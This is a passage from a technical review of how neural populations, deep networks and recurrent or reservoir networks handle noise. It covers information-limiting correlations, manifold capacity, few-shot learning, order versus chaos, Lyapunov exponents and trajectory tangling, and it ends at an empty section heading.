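Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, recorded 1,031 to 2,191 neurons at once in each of five mice, mainly in the primary visual cortex. The mice viewed moving gratings tilted 30 degrees to one side or the other. As more neurons were included, (d′)² levelled off beyond about 1,000 neurons, and the saturation formula fitted its growth well. The researchers then shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which preserves the neuron's own variance but destroys its correlations with others. In the shuffled data, (d′)² rose in proportion to the number of neurons.

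The largest noise direction was about ten times as strong as any other, but it had almost no effect on d′ because it was nearly perpendicular to the signal. The third-largest direction accounted for most of the limit on d′. It pointed largely along the signal, and its variance grew with the number of neurons.

In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded fewer neurons, 273 to 386 at a time, but had at least as many trials per stimulus as neurons. They kept neurons that did not respond selectively to the gratings, because such neurons can still carry information through shared noise. If I₀ grows in proportion to n, the saturation formula predicts that 1/I plotted against 1/n is a straight line with intercept ε. The fit was nearly perfect in every session, and the intercept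 was above zero. They extrapolated that tens of thousands of the area's hundreds of thousands of neurons would carry 95% of the available information.

Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) found evidence of greater precision in a larger set of recordings. In *High-precision coding in visual cortex*, they recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once and found that a decoder could discriminate orientations 0.35 degrees apart. Rumyantsev and colleagues had estimated, from a second group of mice, that even an unlimited population could only just distinguish gratings tilted 2.4 degrees to either side, or 4.8 degrees apart. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different stimuli and defined the threshold differently. Marius Pachitariu, a co-author of the larger study, told Janelia, his research institute, that the disagreement might come from the smaller numbers of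 neurons and stimuli in the other studies.

Behavioural evidence does not settle the question. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues compared the neural threshold of 0.35 degrees with behavioural thresholds almost 100 times larger, but Kafashan and colleagues cite behavioural thresholds from 6.6 degrees to 30 or 40 degrees.

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reanalysed some of the high-precision recordings, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. They compared responses to gratings just below and just above 45 degrees. The noise variance along each direction followed a power law, and they measured how each direction's share of the signal (the cos²θᵢ above) depended on that variance. In one mouse, the share grew as the variance raised to a power of about 1.42. The information would be capped only if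 this power exceeded a critical value of 1.86. At 1.42, it should grow roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons would carry about 3.3 times as much. Correcting for the limited number of trials lowered the measured power and left it below the critical value in every animal.

Moosavi and colleagues object mainly to how the earlier work estimated Σ⁻¹. With fewer trials than neurons, the measured covariance matrix has no inverse, so Rumyantsev and colleagues kept only five dimensions in which the stimuli were easy to distinguish. When Moosavi and colleagues applied this method to simulated neurons whose information grows without limit, the estimate still levelled off, because the method discards many weak noise directions that together carry a lot of information. The linear growth in the shuffled data does not rule out this artefact, since shuffling removes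 the correlations that give the noise its weak directions. Moosavi and colleagues also note that fitting the saturation formula well over a limited range of n can't establish a cap, because a curve that keeps rising slowly may fit equally well.

Their conclusion also relies on extrapolation. They estimated the alignment between noise and signal from subpopulations of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons, then extended the fitted power laws to populations of any size. They acknowledge that noise in the eye must eventually limit the information, and a limit that matters only far beyond 20,000 neurons would barely show in these data. The recordings consistently show that correlated noise makes neurons redundant, but they do not establish that the information levels off near 1,000 neurons, or that it does so within the visual cortex at all.

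### How many categories a linear readout can separate

For a readout that names objects, a change in pose or lighting also counts as noise. All the states that one object can produce form its *object manifold*, a cloud that is usually much larger than the one produced by repeating a single image. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) calculated how many such clouds a linear readout can classify.

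Their test randomly assigns each of P categories to class A or class B, then checks whether a flat boundary through the origin can put every state of every category on the correct side. When the number of units, n, and the number of categories are both large, the chance that such a boundary exists drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as P/n passes a critical value. This value is the *manifold capacity*, the number of categories per unit that the readout can separate.

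If every category is a single point, the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, each category fills an unbounded flat space of D dimensions. The readout's weights must then be perpendicular to all D directions of each category, or some of its states would end up on the wrong side. P categories use up PD of the n dimensions in this way. The remaining n − PD dimensions can separate 2(n − PD) points, so P = 2(n − PD), and the capacity is

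P/n = 2/(1 + 2D).

With 4,000 units, a readout can separate 8,000 points but only about 195 such categories if D is 20.

Real clouds fall between these extremes. The boundary with the widest margin depends on at most one point from each cloud, called the *anchor point*, which is either one of the cloud's states or a point between them. The anchor point moves when the other clouds or their labels change. The spread of its possible positions determines the cloud's effective radius R, measured relative to the distance between cloud centres, and its effective dimension D. D reflects only the variation that affects the boundary, so for small clouds it can be much lower than a dimension computed from the variance of all the states.

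A cloud then has about the same capacity as a ball with the same R and D. When R√D is well above 1, the result for balls is approximately

P/n ≈ (1 + R²)/(1 + R²D).

This assumes that the clouds have random positions and orientations. If their centres lie in similar directions, the capacity is lower.

### How training reshapes the clouds

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) measured these quantities in networks that classify photographs. In AlexNet, one of these networks, the dimension of the category clouds fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and their radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. With these values, the formula for balls gives a capacity that rises from about 0.019 to 0.12 categories per unit. The lower dimension alone would raise it to 0.074, and the smaller radius alone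 to 0.031.

Cohen and colleagues made a similar comparison layer by layer. They considered balls that had each layer's measured dimension but kept the radius measured in the pixels. The capacity for these balls was 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. Changing only the radius improved capacity little. Direct calculations of capacity, which search for a separating boundary and do not rely on the theory's assumptions about random clouds, agreed well with the predictions.

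The improvement came from training. The same architecture with random weights barely changed the capacity, and shuffling the images among the categories removed the improvement in the trained network. Training also made the cloud centres less similar in direction. Individual operations often had opposing effects. Setting negative activities to zero usually shrank the radius but raised the dimension. Pooling, which keeps the largest activity among neighbouring units, lowered both but often made the centres more similar.

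These networks had learned to classify photographs, so some improvement for photographic categories is unsurprising. In a second test, closer to input noise, Cohen and colleagues shifted or sheared individual photographs by varying amounts, so each cloud contained distorted versions of one image. Capacity again rose from the pixels to the last layer, by almost a factor of 100 for the largest distortions. For shifts, much of the fall in dimension happened in the first layer after the pixels.

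Capacity is an average over random labels, so a network that places all animals near one another would lose capacity, even though this arrangement would help a readout separate animals from vehicles.

### Learning a category from a few examples

Capacity describes a readout fitted to the full clouds. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, studied how well a readout can learn new categories from a few examples. Their readout averages the states of m examples from each of two categories, a and b, and assigns a new item to the category with the nearer average.

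Let R_a and R_b now be the root-mean-square distances of the states from their category's centre, and D_a the number of directions over which the variance of category a is spread. For a new item from category a, the signal-to-noise ratio in the form given by St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, is

SNR = ½ (S + B/m) / √[(1/D_a + O_b + O_ab)/m + O_a].

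The predicted error is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds this ratio.

S is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a². B is a bias equal to R_b²/R_a² − 1. It arises because the average of a few examples from a wide category tends to land far from that category's centre, and therefore from the new item. Errors on items from category a are less likely when category b is wide and more likely when it is narrow.

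The denominator contains the terms due to random variation. The term 1/D_a comes from chance similarity between the new item's deviation from its centre and the deviations of the examples from category a. O_ab measures the overlap between the directions in which the two categories vary. This overlap produces the same kind of chance similarity with the examples from b. O_b is category b's variation along the line between the centres, which shifts the average of b's examples along that line. All three terms shrink as m grows, because averaging more examples brings each average closer to its true centre.

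O_a is the variation of category a along the line between the centres. It is not divided by m because it belongs to the new item, not the examples. Suppose the centres are half a radius apart, so S is 0.25, and 5% of category a's variance lies along that line. Even with unlimited examples, the signal-to-noise ratio cannot exceed 1.12, and the error stays at about 13%. Information-limiting noise sets the same kind of limit, because it also varies along the signal.

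### When more dimensions help and when they hurt

If the centres are still half a radius apart, but the categories have equal radii and no overlap of any kind, the formula reduces to ½S√(mD_a). With one example, the predicted error is 29% in 20 dimensions and 13% in 80, the same as for four examples in 20 dimensions. Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an example's peculiarities have little in common with those of a new item and rarely pull it towards the wrong category.

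In the capacity formula, raising D has the opposite effect because the boundary must classify every state in a cloud correctly. If the cloud is a ball of radius R in D dimensions, a typical state deviates from the centre by about R/√n along a random readout direction of length 1, regardless of D. The most extreme state deviates by R√(D/n), which grows with D. Higher dimension therefore hurts a readout that must classify every state correctly for many categories at once, but helps one that learns from few examples and may make occasional errors. The benefit also depends on keeping the radius fixed. Extra dimensions that add to the total variance lower S, and extra variation along the line between the centres raises O_a.

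Sorscher and colleagues report that these geometric quantities accurately predict the learner's performance in all their simulations. The simulations used states of artificial networks and states recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. They measured the error of the nearest-average rule applied to these states, not the error of a monkey learning a category.

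Researchers can use the same formula to trace differences in accuracy to their causes. St-Yves and colleagues used brain scans of people viewing images and found that accuracy varied across the human visual cortex mainly because the distance between category centres varied. Across most layers of artificial networks, the main cause was differences in dimension. A brain region and a network layer can therefore reach similar accuracy with differently shaped clouds. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the theory to the language model Llama-3-8B and reports layer-by-layer patterns specific to language models.

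A 2026 extension, *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, covers many tasks that depend on the same few hidden variables, such as an object's position and size. After a readout has learned from p examples, its average error is approximately

E = (1/π) arctan √[π/(2pc²PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1].

Here c measures how strongly single units follow the hidden variables, and PR is the effective dimension of the states. The term f is higher when the network represents different variables along separate directions, and s is higher when little noise lies along those directions. PR multiplies p, just as D_a multiplies m in the simplified formula for few examples, so doubling the dimension has the same effect as doubling the number of examples if the other terms stay the same. With unlimited examples, the remaining error depends only on f and s, not on the dimension.

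## How small input differences grow or shrink inside a network

The layers of a network can amplify or shrink input noise before it reaches the readout. A difference that doubles at every layer is about a thousand times larger after ten layers, and one that halves is about a thousand times smaller. Whether differences will grow or shrink is easiest to predict in networks with random weights, because their behaviour follows from a few calculable averages.

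### The stretch factor of a random layer

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analysed deep networks with random weights and very wide layers. In such a network, unit i receives the total input

h_i = Σ_j W_ij φ(h_j) + b_i,

where the sum runs over the n units of the previous layer. The activation function φ turns a unit's total input into its activity. A common choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The weights W_ij are independent random numbers with a mean of zero and a variance of σ_w²/n, and the biases b_i have a variance of σ_b². It is convenient here to let the state h list the total inputs, one step before the activities.

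Each total input is a sum of very many small random terms, so across a layer the inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and some variance q. This is the *mean-field* approach, which replaces the details of a unit's many partners with their average. The variance in the next layer is

q_next = σ_w² ⟨φ(√q z)²⟩ + σ_b²,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over a normally distributed z with mean 0 and variance 1. In tanh networks, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers, whatever the length of the original input.

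Now give the network a second input that is almost the same as the first, so that the two states in some layer differ by a small vector u. The total input to unit i in the next layer then differs by about Σ_j W_ij φ′(h_j) u_j, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. Because the weights are independent and average zero, the products of different terms cancel on average when one squares this sum. What remains is

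(σ_w²/n) Σ_j φ′(h_j)² u_j².

If u has no particular relation to h, this is the average of u_j² multiplied by a single factor,

χ = σ_w² ⟨φ′(√q* z)²⟩.

χ is the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby states. Larger weights raise χ, while saturation lowers it because a unit on the flat part of its activation curve hardly responds to a small change.

In a tanh network without biases and with σ_w² = 2.54, the variance q settles at 1, because the average of tanh² is then 0.394 and 2.54 × 0.394 is about 1. The average squared slope is 0.464, so χ is 2.54 × 0.464, or about 1.18. If σ_w² is 0.8 instead, the activities shrink towards zero, where tanh has a slope of 1, so χ is 0.8.

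### Order, chaos and saturation

Small changes in χ have a large effect in a deep network. With χ at 1.2, twenty layers multiply the squared distance by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so the distance grows by a factor of about 6.2. With χ at 0.8, they multiply the squared distance by about 0.012, so the distance shrinks to about a ninth. Poole and colleagues call networks with χ below 1 *ordered* and networks with χ above 1 *chaotic*.

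The difference cannot grow exponentially forever. Both states have an average squared entry of q*, so their average squared difference per unit is 2q*(1 − c), where c is the correlation between them. In an ordered network, c approaches 1 and the two states merge. In a chaotic one, c falls to a fixed value c* below 1, and the distance stops growing. How soon this happens depends on the size of the original difference. If the squared difference starts at a millionth of q* and χ is 1.2, it needs about 76 layers to reach q*. After 20 layers, the two states would still be very close together, even though the network is chaotic. Poole and colleagues use the term *transient chaos* because a feedforward network stops after a finite number of steps.

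Both regimes destroy information about how similar two inputs were. In a very deep ordered network, every input leads to nearly the same state, so a readout with even a little noise of its own can't tell the inputs apart. In a very deep chaotic network without biases, c* is 0, so two copies of a photograph that differ only in their grain end up as far apart as photographs of a cat and a lorry. Biases reduce this effect because they add the same numbers to both states, which pulls the states together.

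However, chaotic networks can compute more complicated functions. Poole and colleagues followed a circle of inputs through networks with 1,000 units per layer. In the ordered regime the circle contracted, but in the chaotic regime it folded into a tangled curve whose curvature grew exponentially with depth. They proved that shallow networks cannot efficiently reproduce the functions that such deep random networks typically compute. Whether this complexity is useful depends on the task, because the same folding separates nearby points that may differ only by noise.

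These results hold exactly only for infinitely wide layers. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares the change at χ = 1 to physical transitions that involve an absorbing state, which a system can enter but never leave. A pair of identical network states is absorbing in this sense, because a deterministic network can never separate them again. The paper concludes that the infinite-width theory may be a good starting point for networks of practical width.

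### How deep a random network can be and still learn

In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) used the loss of information to derive a limit on depth. The correlation between two states approaches c* exponentially, so after ℓ layers the remaining deviation is proportional to e^(−ℓ/ξ). The constant ξ is measured in layers and equals −1/ln χ in an ordered network. It is about 4.5 layers for χ = 0.8, about 19.5 for χ = 0.95, and infinite at χ = 1. In a chaotic network, ξ depends on how quickly the correlation settles at c*, not on χ directly. It is about 14 layers for the tanh network with χ = 1.18.

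Training also passes information backwards through the network. To adjust a weight in an early layer, it calculates a gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with that weight. This calculation runs back through the later layers, each of which again multiplies the average squared gradient by χ. Over 20 layers, the gradient therefore grows or shrinks by the same factors as a small difference between states. Schoenholz and colleagues tested this in networks with 240 layers of 300 units. Gradients shrank exponentially in ordered networks and grew exponentially in chaotic ones, over many orders of magnitude.

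They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and on small photographs. Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, where the deviation from c* has shrunk by a factor of about 400. This limit is about 27 layers for χ = 0.8 and about 117 for χ = 0.95. Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for the number six, but the limit looked much the same for both data sets, two training methods and several training times. The limit concerns only whether a network can fit its training data. Networks near χ = 1, the *edge of chaos*, do not necessarily generalise better, and how well fixed random networks perform there is a separate question.

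*Dropout*, a training method that silences randomly chosen units, adds noise inside the network, so two passes of the same input produce different states. In a network without biases, silencing 1% of the units reduces the correlation between two such passes from 1 to 0.99 after a single layer. Identical states then no longer stay identical from layer to layer, and the sharp transition at χ = 1 disappears, as does the infinite ξ. In the experiments, even 1% dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

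### Skip connections, normalisation and training

Current language models are not plain chains of layers. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) reports that researchers had extended the mean-field analysis to convolutional, recurrent and residual networks. The effect of the residual stream can be worked out with the same averages.

Suppose that each layer of a random network first rescales a copy of the stream so that its average squared entry is 1. This step is a simple form of *normalisation*. The layer processes the copy and adds a result that also has an average squared entry of 1 and a direction unrelated to the stream. If the stream starts with an average squared entry of 1, this average has reached ℓ by the time layer ℓ receives it. The rescaling divides any squared difference in the stream by ℓ before the layer processes it. If the processing multiplies squared differences by χ, the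 squared difference in the stream grows by a factor of only

1 + χ/ℓ.

The 1 comes from the part that the stream carries over unchanged. For χ = 1.2, the factors for 20 layers multiply to about 35, close to the plain chain's 38. But the stream has grown too, to an average squared entry of 21, so the squared difference relative to the stream has grown by a factor of only 1.7. For χ = 0.8, this relative difference shrinks to 0.58 of its original value, where the plain chain would reduce it to 0.012. The relative difference matters because the model rescales the stream once more before its final readout. It grows or shrinks roughly as a power of depth instead of exponentially, so whether the network is ordered or chaotic matters much less.

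The residual network limits the growth of differences by combining normalisation with a carried-over stream that keeps getting longer. Normalisation alone is not enough. If a plain tanh network without biases rescales its total inputs to an average square of 1 in every layer, the rescaling cancels the effect of larger weights, and χ is always the ratio of the two averages from the earlier example, 0.464/0.394, or about 1.18. Such a network is always chaotic, and 20 layers multiply a small squared difference by about 26.

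In DeepSeek's V4 models, the matrix that mixes the widened residual stream cannot enlarge the difference between two states, so any growth in that difference must come from what the layers add to the stream.

χ averages over random weights and random directions, and a trained network has neither. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that training enlarged small areas of input space near class boundaries much more than areas elsewhere. The same noise can therefore grow for an ambiguous image and shrink for a clear one, so a trained network has no single stretch factor. Some trained language models also have neighbourhoods in which a push on the state has almost no later effect, and the edges of these neighbourhoods sharpen with depth.

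The mean-field calculation averages over directions, so it avoids the huge overestimates that come from multiplying Lipschitz constants across layers. But it describes a network at the start of training, so it is most useful for choosing initial weights and helps little in predicting which differences the trained network will amplify.

### Growth over time and the Lyapunov exponent

A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself, so a small difference can grow over time in the same way as it grows through layers. If δ(t) is the difference between two almost identical states after time t, the *Lyapunov exponent* is

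λ = lim (1/t) ln(‖δ(t)‖ / ‖δ(0)‖),

where t goes to infinity and the initial difference is infinitesimally small. With an exponent of 10 per second, the difference doubles about every 69 milliseconds and grows by a factor of about 22,000 in a second. With a negative exponent it dies out. A layer with factor χ corresponds to an exponent of ½ ln χ per layer, because χ refers to the squared distance. That is 0.091 for χ = 1.2 and −0.112 for χ = 0.8.

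A network with n units has n Lyapunov exponents, each giving the average exponential rate at which small differences grow or shrink along one direction in state space. Almost any small difference eventually grows or shrinks at the rate given by the largest exponent. The network is chaotic if at least one exponent is positive and its activity stays bounded.

Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in Random Neural Networks*, found a sharp transition to chaos in a large recurrent network without external input. Its units follow

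τ dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j W_ij tanh(h_j),

where τ is a time constant and the random weights have a variance of γ²/n. When all units are close to zero, tanh(h_j) is nearly equal to h_j, so the equation becomes linear. A large random matrix of this kind has eigenvalues that fill a disc of radius γ in the complex plane. The term −h_i reduces all their growth rates by 1, so the fastest-growing pattern grows at a rate of (γ − 1)/τ. If γ is below 1, every pattern dies out and the network falls silent. If γ is above 1, silence is unstable. In the limit of infinitely many units, the network then generates irregular activity without end, and two almost identical states move apart exponentially.

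External input can suppress chaos in a recurrent network. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2010), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, drove a chaotic network with an oscillating signal. As they increased the signal's strength, the chaotic activity weakened, and above a critical strength only activity that followed the input remained. The input was most effective at a particular nonzero frequency. It suppresses chaos partly through saturation, because pushing units towards the flat ends of their response curves reduces the slopes that amplify differences. The largest Lyapunov exponent therefore depends on both the network and its input, and a network that is chaotic without input may respond reliably to a strong stimulus.

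### One extra spike in the cortex of a rat

Experimenters can estimate how a living brain responds to a minimal disturbance, although they cannot start two copies of it in nearly the same state. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) studied the barrel cortex, the region that processes touch from the whiskers, in living rats. From electrical recordings of single cells, they estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. If a neuron has 1,500 targets, each needs only about a 2% chance of firing one more spike to produce this effect. They also found that a single spike measurably raised the firing rate of the surrounding network.

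If each of the 28 spikes had the same effect, there would be about 780 extra spikes after another step and 22,000 after a third. Total activity does not grow this fast, because some of the extra spikes occur in inhibitory neurons, which suppress others. But the pattern of spikes soon differs from what it would have been without the first extra spike. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's membrane potential fluctuate by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in either direction, regardless of the stimulus.

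Noise of this size would disrupt a code that relies on the exact times of individual spikes, unless the signals were very large, fast events that stood out from the noise. London and colleagues found that such events were very rare in their recordings, so they argued that the cortex mainly uses a *rate code*, which carries information in the number of spikes rather than their precise timing.

The measurement supports the premise of strong amplification better than it supports this conclusion. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from excitatory neurons in the barrel cortex of mice that were actively touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes fell within millisecond-scale periods after a touch began. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if spikes occurred independently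 at random, and often varied as little as is mathematically possible. These neurons lie in layer 4, which receives much of the direct sensory input, so their reliability may not extend to the rest of the cortex. But the study shows that at least some cortical neurons can respond to natural input with little noise.

*A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* also reviews experiments in which stimulating a single neuron affected behaviour. Stimulation evoked a whisker movement when the neuron was in the motor cortex, and had a weak but statistically significant effect on the animal's behaviour when it was in the barrel cortex. These results are consistent with strong amplification, but they also mean that the effect of a few extra spikes is not always lost in the noise.

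### Chaos that keeps different inputs apart

Whether chaos ruins a timing code depends on how far apart the responses to the same input are, compared with the responses to different inputs. *Encoding in Balanced Networks* (Lajoie, Lin and colleagues, 2016) compared these distances in simulations. The standard network had 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory spiking neurons, and each neuron received about 20 random connections from each type. Each neuron also received its own fluctuating external signal. The researchers repeated exactly the same signals from different starting states, with no other source of randomness, so all the variation between repetitions came from chaos.

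They measured the distance X between two responses to the same input and the distance Y between responses to two different inputs. Both settled around steady averages within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. X stayed above zero, as it must in a chaotic network, but was smaller than Y. When the two inputs were less than 90% similar, the averages of X and Y were more than two standard deviations apart. Small differences grew exponentially only up to a limit, as in the deep networks, and here the limit was well below the distance between responses to different inputs.

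The reason is that only about 8% of the network's Lyapunov exponents were positive, so the responses to one input spread out along relatively few of the 500 directions. At any moment, these directions lined up mostly with the activities of a small group of neurons, and this group changed over time. The other neurons behaved almost identically in every repetition. When Lajoie and colleagues replaced the network's internal signals with independent random spikes at the same average rates, the neurons became less reliable. Treating chaos as independent noise therefore overestimates how much it disrupts the response.

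A simple readout could use this reliability. It formed a weighted sum of the neurons' recent spikes and responded if the sum crossed a threshold at any point in a 1.25-second window. After training on 50 responses to each of two inputs, it classified new responses perfectly until the inputs were about 90% similar. It relied on a few neurons that fired at precise moments. Randomly shifting every spike by up to 25 milliseconds in either direction reduced its performance on similar inputs halfway to chance, even when the researchers trained it on shifted spikes.

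The connections that created the chaos also spread information through the network. In one test, half of the neurons received the same external signals for both inputs, and the readout used only neurons from this half. The readout could still often distinguish the inputs, because the connections had carried the difference over from the other half. When the random spikes replaced the connections, the readout failed completely.

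This reliability required strong input. When the researchers weakened the fluctuations in the external signals and adjusted the signals' mean to keep the firing rate constant, more Lyapunov exponents became positive, much as one would expect given that input suppresses chaos. Perfect classification became impossible once about 11% of the exponents were positive, which happened when the external fluctuations were about 0.9 times as strong as those from within the network.

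Lajoie and colleagues therefore refute a general claim that chaos rules out precise spike timing, but not the measurement in rats. London and colleagues allowed for timing codes if the signals were strong enough, and the simulated network produced precise spike timing only when external input was about as strong as its internal activity. The simulation also left out biological noise, such as the random failure of synapses to release their transmitter. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, included this noise in a detailed model of rat cortex. The random release made the model's activity diverge rapidly, but even weak input from the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex, could temporarily overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike times. If the model is right, reliable timing may not always require input as strong as in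 the simpler network.

### Trajectory tangling

Lyapunov exponents are hard to estimate from recordings of a brain, because an experimenter rarely observes two states that differ only by a tiny amount. *Trajectory tangling* uses the states that happen to occur. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* defines it as the occurrence of similar states with very different rates of change. For the state h(t) at time t, with rate of change v(t), the usual measure is

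Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖v(t) − v(t′)‖² / (‖h(t) − h(t′)‖² + ε).

The maximum runs over all other recorded times t′, including those from other conditions, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Two simple trajectories show what Q measures. If the state moves around a circle, h = (cos t, sin t), the difference between two velocities is always as large as the difference between the corresponding states, so Q is close to 1 everywhere. If the state follows a figure of eight, h = (sin t, sin 2t), it passes through the origin at t = 0 and t = π, with velocities of (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The squared difference between these velocities is 4 and the distance between the states is zero, so with ε = 0.01, Q reaches 400. Adding a third unit with the activity cos t would remove the crossing. Its activity is 1 on the first pass and −1 on the second, so the two states are 2 apart and the ratio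 for this pair is about 1. Another pair of times now gives the largest ratio, and Q at t = 0 falls from 400 to about 9.5.

Tangling matters for noise if the network generates its own activity. The current state then determines the rate of change, v = F(h), so F must turn a small difference between states into a large difference between velocities wherever the trajectory is tangled. Apart from the constant ε, the square root of Q is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of F. No smooth F could produce both velocities at the crossing of the figure of eight, and noise near the crossing could send the state down the wrong branch. The argument fails if external input helps to determine the velocity, because the network can then leave the same state in different directions without being sensitive to noise.

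Recordings from motor cortex fit this reasoning. When animals turned a pedal by hand, the trajectories of muscle activity were often highly tangled, but those of motor cortex activity were much less so. The same difference appeared when monkeys reached for targets and when rodents walked or reached for food. It did not appear in the primary visual or somatosensory cortex, which depend more directly on sensory input. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* later reported low tangling in both hemispheres, even though only one mainly controls the moving arm.

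The study that introduced the measure also calculated which activity patterns would contain muscle-like commands while keeping tangling as low as possible. These patterns resembled the recorded motor cortex activity, which supports the idea that the cortex adds signals beyond the muscle commands to keep its states apart, as the third unit does in the example. The evidence about robustness is still indirect, because comparing naturally occurring trajectories does not show what would happen after a disturbance.

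Tangling in the visual cortex of mice depended on whether they were running. Horrocks, Rodrigues and Saleem (2024), in *Flexible neural population dynamics govern the speed and stability of sensory encoding*, recorded 1,583 neurons in the primary visual cortex of five mice as they watched moving dots while standing still or running on a wheel. When the mice stood still, tangling rose after the dots appeared, peaked at about 400 milliseconds and returned to its starting level at about 800. When they ran, it rose only slightly and returned to its starting level within about 200 milliseconds.

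Running also moved the trajectories for different dot speeds about twice as far apart, with an average distance of 5.95 instead of 2.87. This alone would not explain the lower tangling, because stretching a whole trajectory increases its velocities and distances by the same factor, which cancels in Q if ε is negligible. However, the paths were also more direct in running mice. The state travelled 3.2 times the straight-line distance between its resting position and its position during the stimulus, compared with 7.8 times in still mice, where it often moved in spirals.

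Horrocks and colleagues could read the dots' speed from the neural activity more accurately when the mice ran, with the largest improvement soon after the dots appeared. In running mice, a readout fitted to activity 100 to 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared reached 58% of the performance of readouts fitted to later times when tested at those times, compared with 25% in still mice. Horrocks and colleagues suggest that lower tangling makes the response more robust to noise. But running also changed many other things, including the correlations between neurons, and visual input strongly affects how activity in this area develops. A direct test would require disturbing the neurons while the mouse stands or runs and measuring how quickly the activity returns to its path.

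## Separating inputs while ignoring noise in fixed random networks

Learning changes the connections of a brain or a trained network, so it is hard to tell how much of the network's robustness comes from f, the map from input to state, and how much from the readout g. *Reservoir computing* keeps f fixed. A recurrent network with random connections, the reservoir, turns a stream of inputs into states, and training changes only a linear readout of these states. The readout can't give two inputs different answers if they lead to the same state, and it is difficult to train if noisy copies of one input lead to very different states.

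### Fading memory and separation

In its basic form, a reservoir follows

h_t = φ(W h_(t−1) + u x_t),

where x_t is the input at step t, u spreads it over the units and W holds the random connections. The output is w · h_t, and training adjusts only the weights w. Legenstein and Maass (2005), in *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?*, trace the idea to two models that appeared independently in 2002. The liquid state machine used spiking neurons and the echo state network used units with S-shaped response curves.

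A useful reservoir needs *fading memory*, meaning that its state depends only on recent input, up to some finite precision. Ordered networks have this property, but in chaotic ones the starting state keeps affecting activity and acts as noise for the readout. A reservoir also needs *separation*, meaning that input streams that differed in the recent past should leave it in different states. Chaotic networks separate inputs well, but very ordered ones do so only weakly.

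Without the nonlinearity φ, the conflict has no solution. Boutaib (2024), in *Separation Capacity of Linear Reservoirs with Random Connectivity Matrix*, analyses this case, where the final state is

h_T = u x_T + W u x_(T−1) + … + W^T u x_0.

The state is a weighted sum of past inputs, so the distance between two states depends only on the difference between the two input streams. The reservoir stretches that difference by the same amount whether it is noise or signal. For large reservoirs with independent Gaussian weights, Boutaib finds that separation is best balanced when the weights have a standard deviation of about 1/√n. This is also the scale (γ = 1) at which small patterns of activity stop dying out in the random networks of the previous section. But Boutaib treats separation as a precondition for learning in general, and warns that forcing full separation may make a specific task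 harder to learn.

### Threshold networks at the edge of chaos

In 2004, Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger tested whether reservoirs work best between order and chaos. As Legenstein and Maass describe the study, each unit in their networks was either on or off and received input from K randomly chosen units and from an external stream of random bits. To determine whether a network was ordered or chaotic, they considered two different starting states followed by the same input and asked whether the number of units that differed between the two cases grew.

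Each unit sends its output to K others on average. If one unit differs between the two copies of the network, and each of its targets has probability P of changing its own output as a result, about KP units will differ at the next step. The boundary is therefore at P = 1/K, with small differences growing above it and dying out below it.

Bertschinger and Natschläger also measured how far apart two different input streams drove the network's states, and subtracted the distance that remained when only the starting states differed. The difference peaked at the boundary between ordered and chaotic networks. It was small in ordered networks, where both distances were small, and in chaotic ones, where both were large.

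Performance peaked near the boundary too. The task was to report whether the number of high bits among three successive past inputs was odd. A linear readout cannot compute this from the bits themselves, so the network has to store the bits and combine them nonlinearly. However, performance also fell as the constant part of the input increased, which the theory did not explain.

*At the Edge of Chaos* (Bertschinger, Natschläger and Legenstein, 2004), a companion paper, found the same peak for randomly chosen functions of the last five bits. It also showed that networks can reach the boundary by adjusting their own weights. Each unit uses the distance between its total input and its threshold to estimate the probability that changing a single input would flip its output. It then shrinks its incoming weights if that probability is above 1/K and enlarges them if it is below. Networks that started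 clearly chaotic or clearly ordered came to perform as well on the three-bit task as networks whose weights the researchers had set to the critical value.

In these experiments, the networks only had to ignore differences in their starting states. Robustness to input noise needs a separate test, with noisy copies of the inputs.

### Kernel rank and generalisation rank

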